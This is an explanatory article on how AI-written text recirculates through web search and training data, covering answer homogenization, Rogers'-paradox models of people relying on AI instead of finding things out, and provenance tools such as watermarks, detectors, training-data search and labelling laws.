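A model that retrieves web pages can encounter its own text without any new training. Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, simulated this with 1,019 questions, such as which video games are the best of all time. They started from web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question. A model answered the question ten times from those pages, then expanded one of its answers into an online article. The article replaced one of the pages or joined the pool that the model could search, and the model answered again. In the most extreme version, the model's articles replaced all the pages at once.

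In this study, a simulation counted as collapsed when all ten answers listed exactly the same things or, for questions without a list, paraphrased one another. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse, which occurred with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the largest and most realistic test, which used a growing pool of pages and 742 questions comparing things such as products or places, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74%.

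Chance partly determined what survived. The game *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers to the video game question and in none of the last ten, though nothing about the game had changed.

Part of the reason is that models are more likely to cite articles based on their own answers. In an early round, the model cited 38.9% of its own articles, 9.4% of the web pages that a detector classed as AI-written, and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Better writing explains only some of this difference. Among pages with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model still cited its own articles almost three times as often as the others. Druck and Smith can't tell whether the articles' content or their style led the model to cite them more.

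The low figure for other AI-written pages matters because a detector classed 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as AI-written. Most of those pages were probably not a model's answer to the same question, so they may not have the same effect. Teachers could unintentionally create conditions closer to those in the simulation. If hundreds of them ask the same chatbot for the causes of the First World War and post the resulting worksheets, a pupil who later asks that chatbot the same question may get an answer based on its earlier ones.

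The simulations probably overstate how fast the narrowing happens, since nobody else published anything while they ran. Druck and Smith also left out factual questions with a single correct answer, where ten identical replies would be a good result, so their study is evidence about homogenization and perhaps framing. It doesn't show that a false date would displace a true one, and the search results would still include pages with the correct date.

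### Better models, lasting errors

The available figures show new models getting better at predicting text, which suggests that AI text on the web is not ruining training data in general. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the average penalty (the −log p used in pretraining) for each of the company's measured models on text the models had not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the penalty fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls.

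The reason for the sudden change is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had neglected this stage of training and then applied two years of research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the test set is small and mentions, but doubts, a suspicion that OpenAI's way of measuring produced the shape of the curve. Neither point supports the claim of general decline, which would require the penalty to rise.

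The quality of the data has improved too, at least after filtering. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on a public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, combined with each year's published training methods. They estimated that better corpora made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A developer in 2025 could clearly still assemble a better corpus than one in 2019, although AI text had been spreading across the web for the last few of those years. The AI text may have done some harm that better selection outweighed. The tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

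None of this work tested lessons. OpenAI's measurements used code from its own codebase, and a model can become much better at predicting code without learning any history. That code may also be easier for later models to predict if earlier models wrote some of it.

Even a measurement on school subjects could miss particular errors, because the penalty is an average over all tokens. Suppose an error affects one token in ten million and lowers the model's probability for the right token from 0.8 to 0.1. The penalty on that token rises by ln 8, about 2.1, but the average rises by only 0.0000002. Canceling a year's improvement at the recent rate would take about 750,000 such errors.

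The average can also improve when a model learns an error, if the test text repeats that error. A stronger model may need fewer examples to learn a rare fact, and there is no obvious reason it would need more to learn a rare falsehood.

Further training after this first stage can remove some errors, and stronger models should be best at correcting the ones they can check by reasoning. A model that solves hard equations will probably detect that dividing x² = 3x by x loses the solution x = 0, whatever its training text contained. It can't derive the date of a minor battle by reasoning, so if every available page gives the wrong date, a stronger model will repeat that date more reliably.

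## Mathematical models that include the people who write

In the training experiments, a researcher decided how much fresh text each new AI received. On the web, that amount depends on the people who write the text, and they can now ask an AI instead of finding things out for themselves. Several mathematical models include this choice, and two of them start from a puzzle about copying that predates the web.

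### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves what behaviour currently works, which takes time or puts them in danger. Others avoid both by copying a random member of the previous generation.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1, finding it out costs c, and the environment changes with probability u in each generation. A snerdwump that finds out gets 1 − c, whatever the others do. If a share p of the population copies, a copier's average benefit V satisfies

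V = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pV].

When an animal copies another, the one it copies either found out for itself (probability 1 − p) or was also a copier (probability p). In both cases, the copy is useful only if the environment hasn't changed since.

With c = 0.3 and u = 0.05, finding out yields 0.70. Copying yields 0.95 when hardly anyone does it, about 0.90 when half the population does, and only 0.49 when 95% do, because most copies are then many generations old. Copying therefore spreads until it also yields 0.70, which happens when about 88% copy. Everyone then gets the same as if copying had been impossible, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

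Rogers did not conclude that human culture is useless. If culture does benefit people, the benefit must come from something the model leaves out, perhaps that people check what they copy.

### Finding out or asking an AI

The second half of Le's paper on model collapse replaces the copied snerdwump with an AI. People need many separate facts, each of which changes with probability u between one AI release and the next. A right answer is worth 1. A person can either find out the answer at cost c and always be right, or ask the AI for free and be right with probability A. People write down what they found or were told, and this text trains the next AI, together with a share s of text that the AI wrote directly. People gradually switch to whichever choice has the higher payoff.

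Suppose A is above 1 − c. Asking then pays more than finding out, so more people ask. Less of what they write is fresh, the next AI learns more from old answers, and A falls. If A drops below 1 − c, finding out pays more, people return to it, and A recovers. The only accuracy at which some people ask, some find out and nobody gains by switching is

A = 1 − c.

With c = 0.3, the AI is right 70% of the time. A company can't raise this figure by building an AI that copies better, because more people would ask it until its accuracy fell back to 70%.

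The next step is to find how much fresh text keeps the AI at that level. Let f be the fresh share of the corpus. With perfect copying, the next AI has a fact right if the fact came from fresh text, or from a copy that was right, and hasn't changed since. At a steady accuracy of 0.70 this gives

0.70 = 0.95 × [f + (1 − f) × 0.70].

Dividing by 0.95 gives 0.737 = 0.70 + 0.30f, so f is about 0.12. This matches the 12% of snerdwumps who still find out for themselves, since the two equations have the same form. If the AI writes 30% of the text directly, people write only 70%, and the share of people who must keep finding out for themselves rises to 0.123/0.7, or about 18%. If the AI writes more than about 88% of the text, it can't stay accurate enough to be worth asking, even if everyone always finds out for themselves.

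These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts for any chatbot. In a subject with c = 0.1, the AI would be right 90% of the time, but about 47% of the text would have to be fresh. Imperfect copying also raises the required share of fresh text. If each copy keeps a fact with probability 0.95, the share in the original example rises from 12% to about 21%. Even school subjects whose facts never change, like algebra, then need some fresh text (about 10% in this example).

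Le checked the equations with a simulation of 4,000 people and 4,000 facts. Average payoffs rose when the AI first appeared, because most people were still finding things out and the AI was accurate, but then fell back to 0.70. If the real loop works this way, early studies of AI's benefits would be too optimistic. More people also had to find things out in the simulation than the simple calculation suggests, about 28% instead of 18% when the AI writes 30% of the text. Each person wrote about one random fact, so more than a third of the facts got no human-written text in a given generation.

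The paradox also applies to an AI that always states the majority view in its corpus. When a fact changes, it keeps giving the old answer until new statements outnumber old ones. In another of Le's simulations, the accuracy of such an AI still settled at 0.70, but the fresh share it needed rose from 12% to 32%.

### Checking the answer

People can do better if they ask the AI, check its answer and find out for themselves only when it is wrong. If a check costs v and always works, a checker's payoff is

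1 − v − (1 − A)c.

Checking and simply asking have the same payoff when this equals A, which gives A = 1 − v/(1 − c). With v = 0.05 and c = 0.3, accuracy is 1 − 0.05/0.7, or about 0.93. The average payoff is also about 0.93, so people are better off than they were without the AI. The result is stable because if accuracy fell a little, checking would catch more mistakes, more people would check, and their corrected text would raise accuracy again.

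This escape requires about 68% of the text to come from people who check, a figure found by putting 0.93 into the equation for the corpus. If the AI writes 30% of the text directly, about 98% of people have to check.

Checks also have to catch enough mistakes to be worthwhile. At an accuracy of 0.70, 30% of answers are wrong, and the checker gains 0.70 by finding a mistake. A check that catches a share k of mistakes therefore has an average benefit of 0.3 × k × 0.7, which exceeds the cost of 0.05 only when k is above about 0.24. Learners in the statistics experiment reported only about 15% of the chatbot's errors while they studied, which suggests that rereading an answer would often not be enough. A link to the exact page of a reliable source could lower v and raise k.

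### When finding out costs some people more

The strict paradox also holds only if everyone faces the same cost. Le spread the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, keeping the average at 0.3, and let the AI write 30% of the text. Accuracy settled at 0.81. People whose cost was below 0.19 found out for themselves, and everyone else asked. The average payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI.

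People who found things out for themselves gained nothing from the AI. Someone for whom the effort of finding out counted as 0.5 gained 0.31, because they could now get 0.81 by asking the AI instead of 0.50 by finding out. So the people who find it hardest to learn for themselves gain most, and they depend on others who keep doing it. More AI-written text lowered accuracy, from 0.84 when the AI wrote none of the text to 0.76 when it wrote 60%.

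This version seems much closer to education, where a chemistry teacher can check a claim about acids in seconds while a pupil might need an afternoon. It is also a good reason not to read Rogers' paradox as proof that AI can't help learners.

### Overriding the AI

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated a similar population in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* before Le derived these formulas. Their 1,000 simulated people could work out the right behaviour for themselves, copy another person, or copy an AI that took on the population's average knowledge at every step. About 58% had the right behaviour in the long run, with or without the AI.

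The researchers then tried two ways of using the AI more carefully. In the first, the AI was unavailable whenever people could expect to do better on their own, much as a school might ban chatbots in history but allow them in maths. This greatly reduced reliance on the AI but did not raise the population's long-run knowledge. In the second, people looked at the AI's answer and could reject it and find out for themselves, as a student might after comparing it with a textbook. This did raise knowledge. The difference is probably that people who judge only the AI's general accuracy use it until it is no better than the alternative, while people who reject a particular wrong answer stop it from spreading.

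Collins and colleagues also tested what happens if using AI makes people worse at finding things out. Each time a simulated person learned from the AI, the success rate of their own attempts fell by a tenth, so ten uses would leave about 35% of the original rate. Knowledge settled at a lower level than without this effect, even though people could still reject wrong answers. Knowledge stayed high when people could also learn from each other, because over time they moved away from the AI. Pupils may not do this on their own, since they would first have to notice that their skills were getting worse.

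The number of AI systems may matter too. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) simulates people who can learn from one another or from three AI systems. In the simulation, directing each learner to a suitable source overcame the paradox.

### Knowledge that narrows

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a loss of variety rather than accuracy. In the model, knowledge is a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, or pay less for an AI sample drawn only from near the centre. *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge*, which republishes part of the paper, explains that the public's picture of the truth is estimated from the 100 most recent samples. As more people choose AI samples, rare ideas disappear from that picture.

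The paper measures the gap between the public picture and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). According to *The Danger of AI-Generated Information*, another republished part, the gap after nine generations is 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as others. A 20% discount on AI samples makes the gap 2.3 times as large, about 0.21. The size of this effect depends on invented settings, including how much of the tails the AI leaves out.

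None of the AI samples in this model are false, so the model describes homogenization better than it describes error. People can prevent the narrowing if they know that rare ideas are valuable and seek them out. As with the proofs about primes, pupils may need a teacher to tell them that the rare ideas exist.

### Advice that makes effort less worthwhile

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the fact that people need two kinds of knowledge at once. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. Working on the case teaches the doctor about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. But the doctor's reward comes almost entirely from helping the patient, so an AI that gives good advice about the patient removes much of the reason to do that work. Medicine then loses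 the small addition to general knowledge.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which measures how much people cut their effort when the return to it falls. If the return halves, effort is multiplied by 0.5^ε, which is a half when ε = 1 and a sixteenth when ε = 4.

The threshold for a trap is ε = 4. When the stock of general knowledge X is very small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than required effort as X shrinks, so a small stock shrinks to zero. A large stock can last, but only while the AI's advice is below a certain accuracy. Above that accuracy, general knowledge eventually disappears whatever its starting level, and the advice becomes useless because nobody can apply it. If ε is below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but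 there is no such trap.

Under fairly mild conditions, welfare first rises and then falls as the advice becomes more accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider rules that would limit its accuracy. They also find that better sharing of what people discover always raises welfare, which makes it a much easier policy to defend.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object to popular summaries that present this collapse as certain. Nobody has measured ε, and it probably differs between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences, legal duties and reputations that keep them learning even when a machine answers well. People may also put the effort they save into other work that adds to public knowledge. And the basic model assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, although AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are a counterexample. Acemoglu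 and colleagues consider an extension in which AI adds some general knowledge, and there the stock can still fall to a low level but no longer to zero.

The appraisal wrongly describes a decline in the AI's own advice as the model's most distinctive prediction. In the original equations, the accuracy of the advice is a fixed number that doesn't depend on how much people know. As general knowledge shrinks, the advice becomes less useful but no less accurate. The model therefore explains why people might stop learning, but connecting this to what later AIs know requires Le's model or Collins's.

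Another objection, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that the model consists of identical groups that never overlap, so no older generation is present to teach a younger one. Robbins argues that including an older generation would change the results about stability. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the model to schools, which exist largely to provide that overlap.

### AI that finds things out

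Le's result that accuracy settles at 1 − c applies to an AI that only copies. Current systems can also run programs, check proofs and search for new results. If an AI's own verified findings made up 30% of the corpus in the first example, they would act as fresh text, and accuracy would be about 0.85 even if everyone only asked the AI. People would then have no reason to go back to finding things out themselves, but they would still be better off than before.

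Collins and colleagues found a similar benefit when their simulated AI could learn from the world successfully and with few resources. When it often reached wrong conclusions, the population ended up knowing less, unless people checked its answers.

### How schools differ from the models

Pupils don't choose freely between finding things out and asking an AI, because teachers set the task and an examination without AI rewards those who learned the subject. Suppose such rules keep half the population in Le's first example finding things out, while the AI writes 30% of the text. Fresh text is then 35% of the corpus, and accuracy is about 0.87. The average payoff is about 0.78, compared with 0.70 under free choice. But those who have to find things out get only 0.70 and would rather ask, so the arrangement lasts only while someone enforces it.

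This calculation probably overstates how much schools help, because it assumes that everything a person learns becomes training text for the next AI. Exams may preserve knowledge in people for decades without adding anything to a training corpus, until some of those people become teachers or write books.

Who publishes can matter more than how many people learn. In the original example, 18% of people must find out if everyone publishes equally. If those who find out publish ten times as much as those who ask, about 2% is enough. If those who ask publish ten times as much, which is plausible when AI writes their posts, about 68% must find out. Teachers and textbook authors are paid to know their subjects and publish far more than pupils, which favours a threshold closer to 2%. But many now use AI to prepare materials, and they count as a fresh source only for the parts they work out or check.

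People in Le's model also move towards the choice that actually benefits them more. Pupils can do this only if they find out when an answer was wrong, and they often don't when the error is hard to notice. If they overestimate the AI's accuracy by 0.1, they keep switching to it until its true accuracy is 0.60. Those who ask it then do worse than they would have without any AI. Regular marking by someone who knows the subject would reduce this overestimate, even if finding out took as much effort as before.

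Finally, in these models, the only benefit of working something out is the answer. A pupil who works out why dividing x² = 3x by x loses a solution can use the idea again next year, so the effort is worth more than one correct answer. Pupils may not consider this when homework is due the next morning. None of these models represents framing either, since Le's facts are either right or wrong and Peterson's distribution has no opposing sides.

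### What researchers could measure

No study has tested on real learners what these models predict about the loop. Le predicts that an AI's long-run reliability will depend on the share of users who verify its answers, and that outdated answers will become most common in fast-changing subjects that rely heavily on copied text. The second prediction is easier to test, because researchers could switch off web search and ask successive AIs about facts that changed on known dates, such as the rules of an examination.

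Researchers disagree about how often an AI should learn from people. In the simulations by Collins and colleagues, updating too rarely harmed knowledge, especially in a fast-changing world. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning across a wide range of conditions, while AIs trained on local or topic-specific data can. The two studies use different measures of success, so both results could hold. Schools could compare a subject-specific tutor with a general one, but a short trial would show little about effects that build up over several generations of AI.

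Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating how strongly effort responds to AI by comparing places that introduce AI assistants at different times. Researchers would count public contributions and distinguish people who contribute less from those who stop. The main difficulty, as with Stack Overflow, is that people may only have moved to private chats. The comparison would also measure how visible contributions respond, which isn't the same as ε. In schools, researchers could record how long pupils work on problems before asking for help, and how many of their own explanations teachers share with colleagues.

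Experimenters could test Le's central result more directly in a laboratory. Participants would answer questions about an invented world whose facts change between rounds. They could pay to look up the current answer or, for free, ask a program that learns from what earlier participants wrote. The experimenters would set the price at 0.1 for some groups and 0.3 for others, then see whether the program's accuracy settles near 0.9 and 0.7. If participants trusted the program too much, its accuracy would settle lower, and the gap would measure how much they overtrusted it.

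## Ways to track where teaching material came from

In the models that include human writers, the accuracy of later AIs depends on how much fresh text reaches them. A developer has to recognise that text to keep it in a corpus. A teacher who downloads a worksheet may also want to know whether a person wrote it. Both need provenance, a record of where a text came from, who or what wrote it, and how it has changed.

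### Notes attached to files

The simplest record is a note inside the file. C2PA, a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, makes such notes hard to forge. A program that creates a picture records what it did and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes. It then signs both with the software company's secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the company signed the note and that nobody has altered the picture since.

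OpenAI's images carry these notes and an invisible watermark, and the company runs a public tool that checks for them, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Claude adds signed notes to the image files it produces, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that re-saving a file, converting it or taking a screenshot can remove them. The parent in Louisville who spotted "Venecky" was looking at a printed page, which has no metadata.

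Text loses the note even more easily, because the note is attached to the file rather than the words. A teacher who copies three paragraphs from a document into a worksheet doesn't copy the note, and neither does software that extracts the words of a web page for a training corpus. Signed metadata can therefore track text from the model to the first file, but little further. It could be more useful for finished books, because a publisher could sign each chapter and a school could then check that its copy is unaltered.

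### A pattern in the choice of words

A watermark stays with a text when someone copies it, because it consists of the words themselves. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple design. Before the model chooses each word, a secret rule marks a share γ of the possible words as favoured, and the software makes the model somewhat more likely to choose one of those. A person who doesn't know the rule will use favoured words at a rate of about γ, just by chance. Software that knows the rule counts the G favoured words among all T words and computes

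z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured words minus the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation of the favoured-word count in unmarked text.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-word lesson contains 130 favoured words. That is 30 more than expected, and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would score that high. A 20-word quiz question with 13 favoured words has the same proportion, 65%, but its z is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked questions of that length would score at least as high. The software can therefore detect the mark in the lesson but not in the quiz question.

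At a constant 65%, z equals 0.3√T, so quadrupling the length of the text doubles z. A worksheet of thirty such questions has 600 words and a z of about 7.3, although no single question would stand out. If the teacher wrote half the questions, z falls to about 3.7.

A stronger push towards favoured words makes the mark recognisable in shorter texts. In an example from the 2023 paper, the marked passage has 28 favoured words, where chance would produce 9. But a strong push also makes the model choose different words than it otherwise would, so later designs try to mark the text without this effect.

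### SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text, which Gemini has used since 2024, is the best-known of these later designs. The software draws several candidates for the next word according to the model's probabilities. It gives each candidate a score calculated from a secret key and the few words before it, then runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. A detector recalculates the scores for a text and averages them, and the average tends to be higher in watermarked text.

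In the standard setting, the watermark doesn't change how likely each word is, averaged over possible keys. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the method to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows pi can later work out where they came from.

Google tried the watermark on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings, according to *Watermarking* (2026). This is good evidence that readers don't mind the watermark, but it doesn't show how often a detector finds the watermark.

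Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested watermark detection with the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open models. They set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. In ordinary prose, it detected 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens, and 56% or 59% at 400 tokens, depending on the model. On computer code, it did barely better than chance, partly because over a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. Their detector simply averaged the scores, and a trained one might have done better.

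Companies report higher detection rates for newer watermarks. OpenAI released one called textGrain in October 2026. 樊 (2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that, at the same 1% target for false flags, it was detectable in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was clearly worse for mathematics. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2026, gives detection rates of 91% to 95% while flagging only 0.1% of unmarked text. These tests used different models and texts, so they don't show which watermark is best.

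*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examined whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court and reported a much less favourable result. A research toolkit's version of SynthID-Text recognised only 20% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones, including a standard sentence from a typing test. That version may be set up quite differently from the one in Gemini, but outsiders can't check. Nemecek's team argues that tests of a published method don't establish how well a company's own system works.

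### Where the mark is weakest

A watermark can only be placed where several words would do equally well. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so there is no choice to carry the watermark. In a history lesson, the watermark is therefore mostly in the connecting prose and hardly at all in the names and dates. A pupil who copies only a false date into some notes copies the error without the watermark. A worked solution that divides x² = 3x by x consists largely of symbols, so even a whole page of it may contain too few free choices for the watermark to be recognised.

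Rewriting or translating a text also weakens the mark, so a page without a detectable mark may still be AI-written. A marked page may contain a person's ideas. For example, if a teacher writes a lesson in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the whole text is marked. A developer who removed all marked pages from a corpus would discard that teacher's new work.

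It is less clear whether light proofreading by a model would make human writing register as AI text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy their own drafts could leave an AI signature in them. In response to similar worries, Anthropic said that nearly all the words in such a draft are still the writer's, so there may be too few corrections to detect. No company has published how often its detector flags human text that a model has edited.

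### Who can check for a mark

Each company has its own key, and no shared detector exists. To check whether any of ten companies' models wrote a worksheet, a teacher would need ten detectors. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts, independently of the others, at least one will flag about 10% of human-written worksheets (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A stricter threshold would reduce these false flags but miss more AI-written text.

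The teacher couldn't use most of these detectors. OpenAI gives access only to researchers and expert organisations it has approved. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview that educational organisations can apply to join. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed this kind of watermark in 2022, said he was "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

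Companies also differ in which text they mark. Anthropic marks text worldwide and has extended the mark to many older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran many college teachers' chatbots. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the European Union. The American teachers in the surveys can therefore make unmarked worksheets with ChatGPT, and those worksheets can end up in the same training data as European ones.

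When AI-written text carries a watermark, the watermark can help show whether a later model trained on that text. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found statistical traces of a watermark in models trained on marked text, even when as little as 5% of the training material was marked. *TextSeal* (2026) presents a watermark meant to reveal when someone trains a model on another model's output. Such traces couldn't show which lesson the text came from, or whether any error came with it.

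### Detectors that don't need a key

Detectors such as Pangram look for patterns typical of AI prose rather than a watermark. They work without help from the model's developer and are the only option for text without a watermark, which includes nearly everything that models wrote before 2026. Their errors on web pages were large enough to distort counts of AI text.

Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that even a false positive rate of 1% is probably too high for education. In a school where 1,000 pupils each write 20 essays a year without AI, that rate would produce 200 false accusations a year. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which such detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers more often, because a limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable.

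The harm from a false flag depends on how the flag is used. Wrongly accusing a pupil is serious, but a publisher who wrongly flags a worksheet only spends time on an extra check. A developer can discard 1% of human-written pages by mistake without much harm, provided that they aren't concentrated in one language or subject.

A school can also set the false positive rate using its own pupils' writing. *Watermarking* cites classroom research by Xie and colleagues (2026) that does this with conformal p-values. The school collects n essays that it knows pupils wrote unaided and runs the detector on each. If k of them score at least as high as a new essay, the new essay gets

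p = (k + 1)/(n + 1).

With 99 essays known to be unaided, a new essay that outscores them all gets a p-value of 1/100, or 0.01. If the school flags only essays with p at or below 0.01, it will wrongly flag at most about 1% of unaided essays, even if the detector is poor, though a poor detector will catch less AI text. This guarantee holds only if the new essay resembles the old ones, so a school can't reliably judge a twelve-year-old's essay against essays by eighteen-year-olds. Schools may also find it increasingly hard to get essays they know are unaided.

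### Dated copies of the web

Archives such as Common Crawl and the Internet Archive store dated copies of web pages. If a false claim is already on a page archived in 2019, ChatGPT didn't start it. A page that first went online after a developer finished collecting a model's training data can't have been in that data, though the model could still retrieve it.

Archive dates can help trace material from a published page to a corpus, and they can rule out possible sources. For example, ChatGPT can't be the origin of "vegetative electron microscopy", because the first suspicious paper containing the phrase came out before ChatGPT did. But the order of two pages doesn't prove that one copied the other, because both may have copied a third that nobody archived. Most lessons are never archived, and an archive date gives only the latest time a page could have been written.

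### Searching a model's training text

To find out whether a model was trained on a particular page, researchers need to know what was in its training corpus, which most companies don't publish. *Dolma* (2024) presents a fully public corpus of three trillion tokens and a small model, OLMo-1B, trained on it, so anyone can check whether that model could have been trained on a particular worksheet.

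*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training text, and shows the documents that contain them. It uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Software can search this list the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating with the rest. For a training text of three trillion tokens, about 42 halvings are enough.

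Exact matching fails once the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer came first. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable, and much worse on snippets of more than 15. Lessons would raise the same problem. A search for "the size of a fox terrier" might find the textbooks that copied the phrase, but a search for "about as big as a small dog" would miss them.

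A match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that page, either, especially if thousands of other pages contain the same phrase. Finding no match can be more informative. If a model repeatedly gives a false date for a minor battle, and researchers find no document that mentions both the battle and that date, the model probably made the error up. This would help separate the errors that models produce afresh (s in the arithmetic of spread) from those they copy. The two kinds need different remedies, because cleaning the corpus does little to prevent errors that models produce afresh.

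### Edit histories and named reviewers

Some open textbooks track provenance in older ways. Wikibooks, a sister project of Wikipedia, keeps every version of each page and records which account made each change. OpenStax, a non-profit publisher at Rice University, names the authors and reviewers in its free textbooks. Readers can report mistakes, subject experts assess the reports, and each book's web page lists past corrections.

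These records cover the point where someone accepts material for publication. They also help people find related errors once one is known. After Wikipedia's editors learned that the toaster's inventor was a hoax, they could use the page history to see what else the same account had added. But the history gave them no earlier warning, and the false name stayed up for ten years even though the full history was public.

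An edit history shows who added a sentence, but not where that person got it. A textbook author can paste a chatbot's paragraph under their own name, and a reviewer can approve it after a quick read. No experiment seems to have tested whether named reviewers make textbooks more accurate. They might, because a person whose name is on a chapter has something to lose if it is wrong.

### Labelling laws in December 2026

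Three sets of rules now require AI companies to identify at least some of what their models produce:

| Rule | Applies from | Text | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: hidden marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Yes, though the code of practice exempts short passages | Lessons are covered, but the duty falls on the AI company |
| EU: visible labels | 2 August 2026 | Only unreviewed text published on matters of public interest | Probably few lessons |
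| China: visible labels and metadata | 1 September 2025 | Yes | No separate rule, but material posted online is covered |
| California: hidden marks and detection tools | 2 August 2026 | No, only images, video and audio | Only pictures and recordings in lessons |

The European rules come from Article 50 of the AI Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains that amendments gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, and postponed the duty to make watermark detection work across companies until 2 February 2027. If companies meet that later date, a teacher may no longer need ten detectors. The law firm COBALT says text in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, so more than three years of AI-written worksheets will stay unmarked.

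In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can comply. About 190 organisations have signed it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the code requires marks only on text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. This cutoff makes sense statistically, but it leaves out single quiz questions and many of a chatbot tutor's replies.

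The duty to add a visible label is narrower. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026), it concerns AI text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. An algebra worksheet almost certainly falls outside this duty. A public web page that teaches people about vaccines might fall under it, until an editor reviews the page and takes responsibility for it. Because the exemption depends on review, a careless review may leave readers with neither a label nor a real check.

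The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including some that grade pupils or decide admissions. These rules concern decisions about pupils more than the accuracy of lessons. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the amendments pushed them back to 2 December 2027.

China's labelling measures are broader for text. Chatbots and writing tools must put a visible notice on what they generate, and files must contain metadata with the provider's name and a number identifying the content. Platforms must check for this metadata, and people who post AI-written material must declare that it is AI-written. A teacher would therefore have to declare an AI-written worksheet when uploading it to a sharing site, but probably not when handing out printed copies.

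California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* tested what 13 companies offered for images and video, and judged that the tools need work. Better tools might help a school check whether a suspicious map was AI-generated, but they wouldn't help with a written explanation that misreads a regression coefficient, because the law doesn't cover text.

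### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia restricts AI text directly instead of relying on labels. In March 2026, editors of the English version adopted a guideline that bans text generated by a language model from new and existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the earlier guideline had banned only new articles that AI wrote from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use machine-assisted translation under certain conditions. The German version had adopted a broad ban in February, with almost two-thirds of voters in support, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

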